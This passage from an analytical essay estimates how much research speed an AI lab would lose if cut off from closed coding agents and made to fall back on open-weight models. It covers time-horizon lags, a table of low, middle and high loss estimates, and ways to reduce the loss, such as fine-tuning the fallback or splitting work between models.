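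Anthropic's code output grew faster. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. If researchers spend half their time coding, Kwa's formula implies that a lab going back one quarter would lose 15% of its research labour, and a lab going back two would lose 44%. But Anthropic's staff also spent those months learning to work with agents and building software around them. A lab would keep those skills and much of that software after a cutoff, so the 44% in particular is too high. All these figures, like those in the previous paragraphs, are losses of labour and don't account for limits on chips.

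### Why the same lag can cost more over time

With a four-month lag, closed models today have a horizon about 2.2 times as long as the fallback's. At the current pace, the horizons a year from now would be about 270 and 126 hours. The ratio would be the same, but the difference would have grown from about 15 hours to about 146.

That alone wouldn't slow the lab down. On today's four-hour tasks, both models would succeed at least 97% of the time, so the loss from using the weaker one would almost disappear. The loss grows only if the lab starts giving agents work that takes a person several weeks. So far, labs have given agents longer tasks whenever a new model made it possible, and the share f rises as they do. In the first formula, raising f from 0.5 to 0.8 doubled the loss even though the two speeds stayed the same.

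A constant lag matters more when progress is faster. When task lengths doubled every seven months, the earlier pace according to Anthropic, a four-month lag meant that closed models could complete tasks only 1.5 times as long as open models could. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. Those three focus mostly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so other research skills may not have sped up as much. The lag might also widen during a long cutoff, which would add to the research speed lost.

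### Low, middle and high estimates

The table uses the first formula and holds the mix of work fixed. Every number in its first three rows is an assumption. In the low case, a lab gives agents a modest share of its work, mostly ordinary tasks on which the best open-weight models nearly match closed ones. In the high case, a lab leaves most of its work to agents, and its fallback is about eight months behind closed models.

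| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work agents can do (f) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Speed on that work with closed tools (s) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Speed on that work with the fallback | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Loss if chips are no limit | 2% | 11% | 33% |
| Months of work lost per year | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Loss if progress grows with the square root of labour | 1% | 5.5% | 18% |
| Months of progress lost per year | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

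The middle case agrees fairly well with the estimates from older tools, which gave 8% and 13% of labour for a four-month lag and 15% for three months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates share some assumptions with the middle case, most importantly that agents do about half the work.

The share of work that agents do, f, matters most. Starting from the middle case and ignoring chips, raising f from 0.3 to 0.8 increases the loss from 5.5% to 23%, while lowering the fallback's speed from 3.5 to 2 increases it from 3% to 17%. A severe limit on chips would reduce the middle case's 11% loss to about 3%. A lab can estimate f from its own records and test the fallback's speed by having some engineers use an open-weight model for a few weeks. It would learn more from that trial than from a more precise public benchmark score.

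The formula also assumes that agents keep the same share of the work after the switch. An engineer who stops trusting the fallback with long tasks will do some of them by hand. If f fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the middle case, the loss would rise from 11% to 18%.

### What the formula leaves out

Switching to the fallback slows engineers while they change scripts and learn how the new model behaves. If, to take an invented figure, they work 20% slower for two weeks, the lab loses the equivalent of two working days. That is about 1% of a year but 3% of a three-month cutoff, so a lab that has already set up and tested its fallback has an advantage if the cutoff is short.

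Cheaper tokens let a lab attempt each task more times, but this helps less than the price suggests because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason. GPT-5 never solves about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If the same is true of an open-weight model, unlimited attempts would raise its success rate on tasks near its own time horizon from one half to at most about two thirds.

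A lab could reduce the loss more by fine-tuning an open-weight model on its own code, past experiments and engineers' corrections. If that raised the fallback's speed from 2.5 to 3, the loss in the middle case would fall from 11% to 6%. Training uses chips and staff time, so it makes sense mainly for large labs or long cutoffs.

Few labs would use one model for everything. In a partial cutoff, a lab could save its remaining closed model for the hardest tasks and give the rest to an open-weight one. If it kept the closed model's speed on four fifths of its agents' work, the loss in the middle case would shrink to about 2%. The same calculation applies to a full cutoff if the best open-weight models match closed ones on ordinary tasks and fall behind only on the hardest fifth of the work.

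For a small group, the estimate's biggest omission is the hardware needed to run the model. If a university group uses eight of its 32 chips to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and progress also grows with the square root of computing power, losing those chips for research slows its progress by 13%, more than twice the slowdown from slower coding in the middle case.
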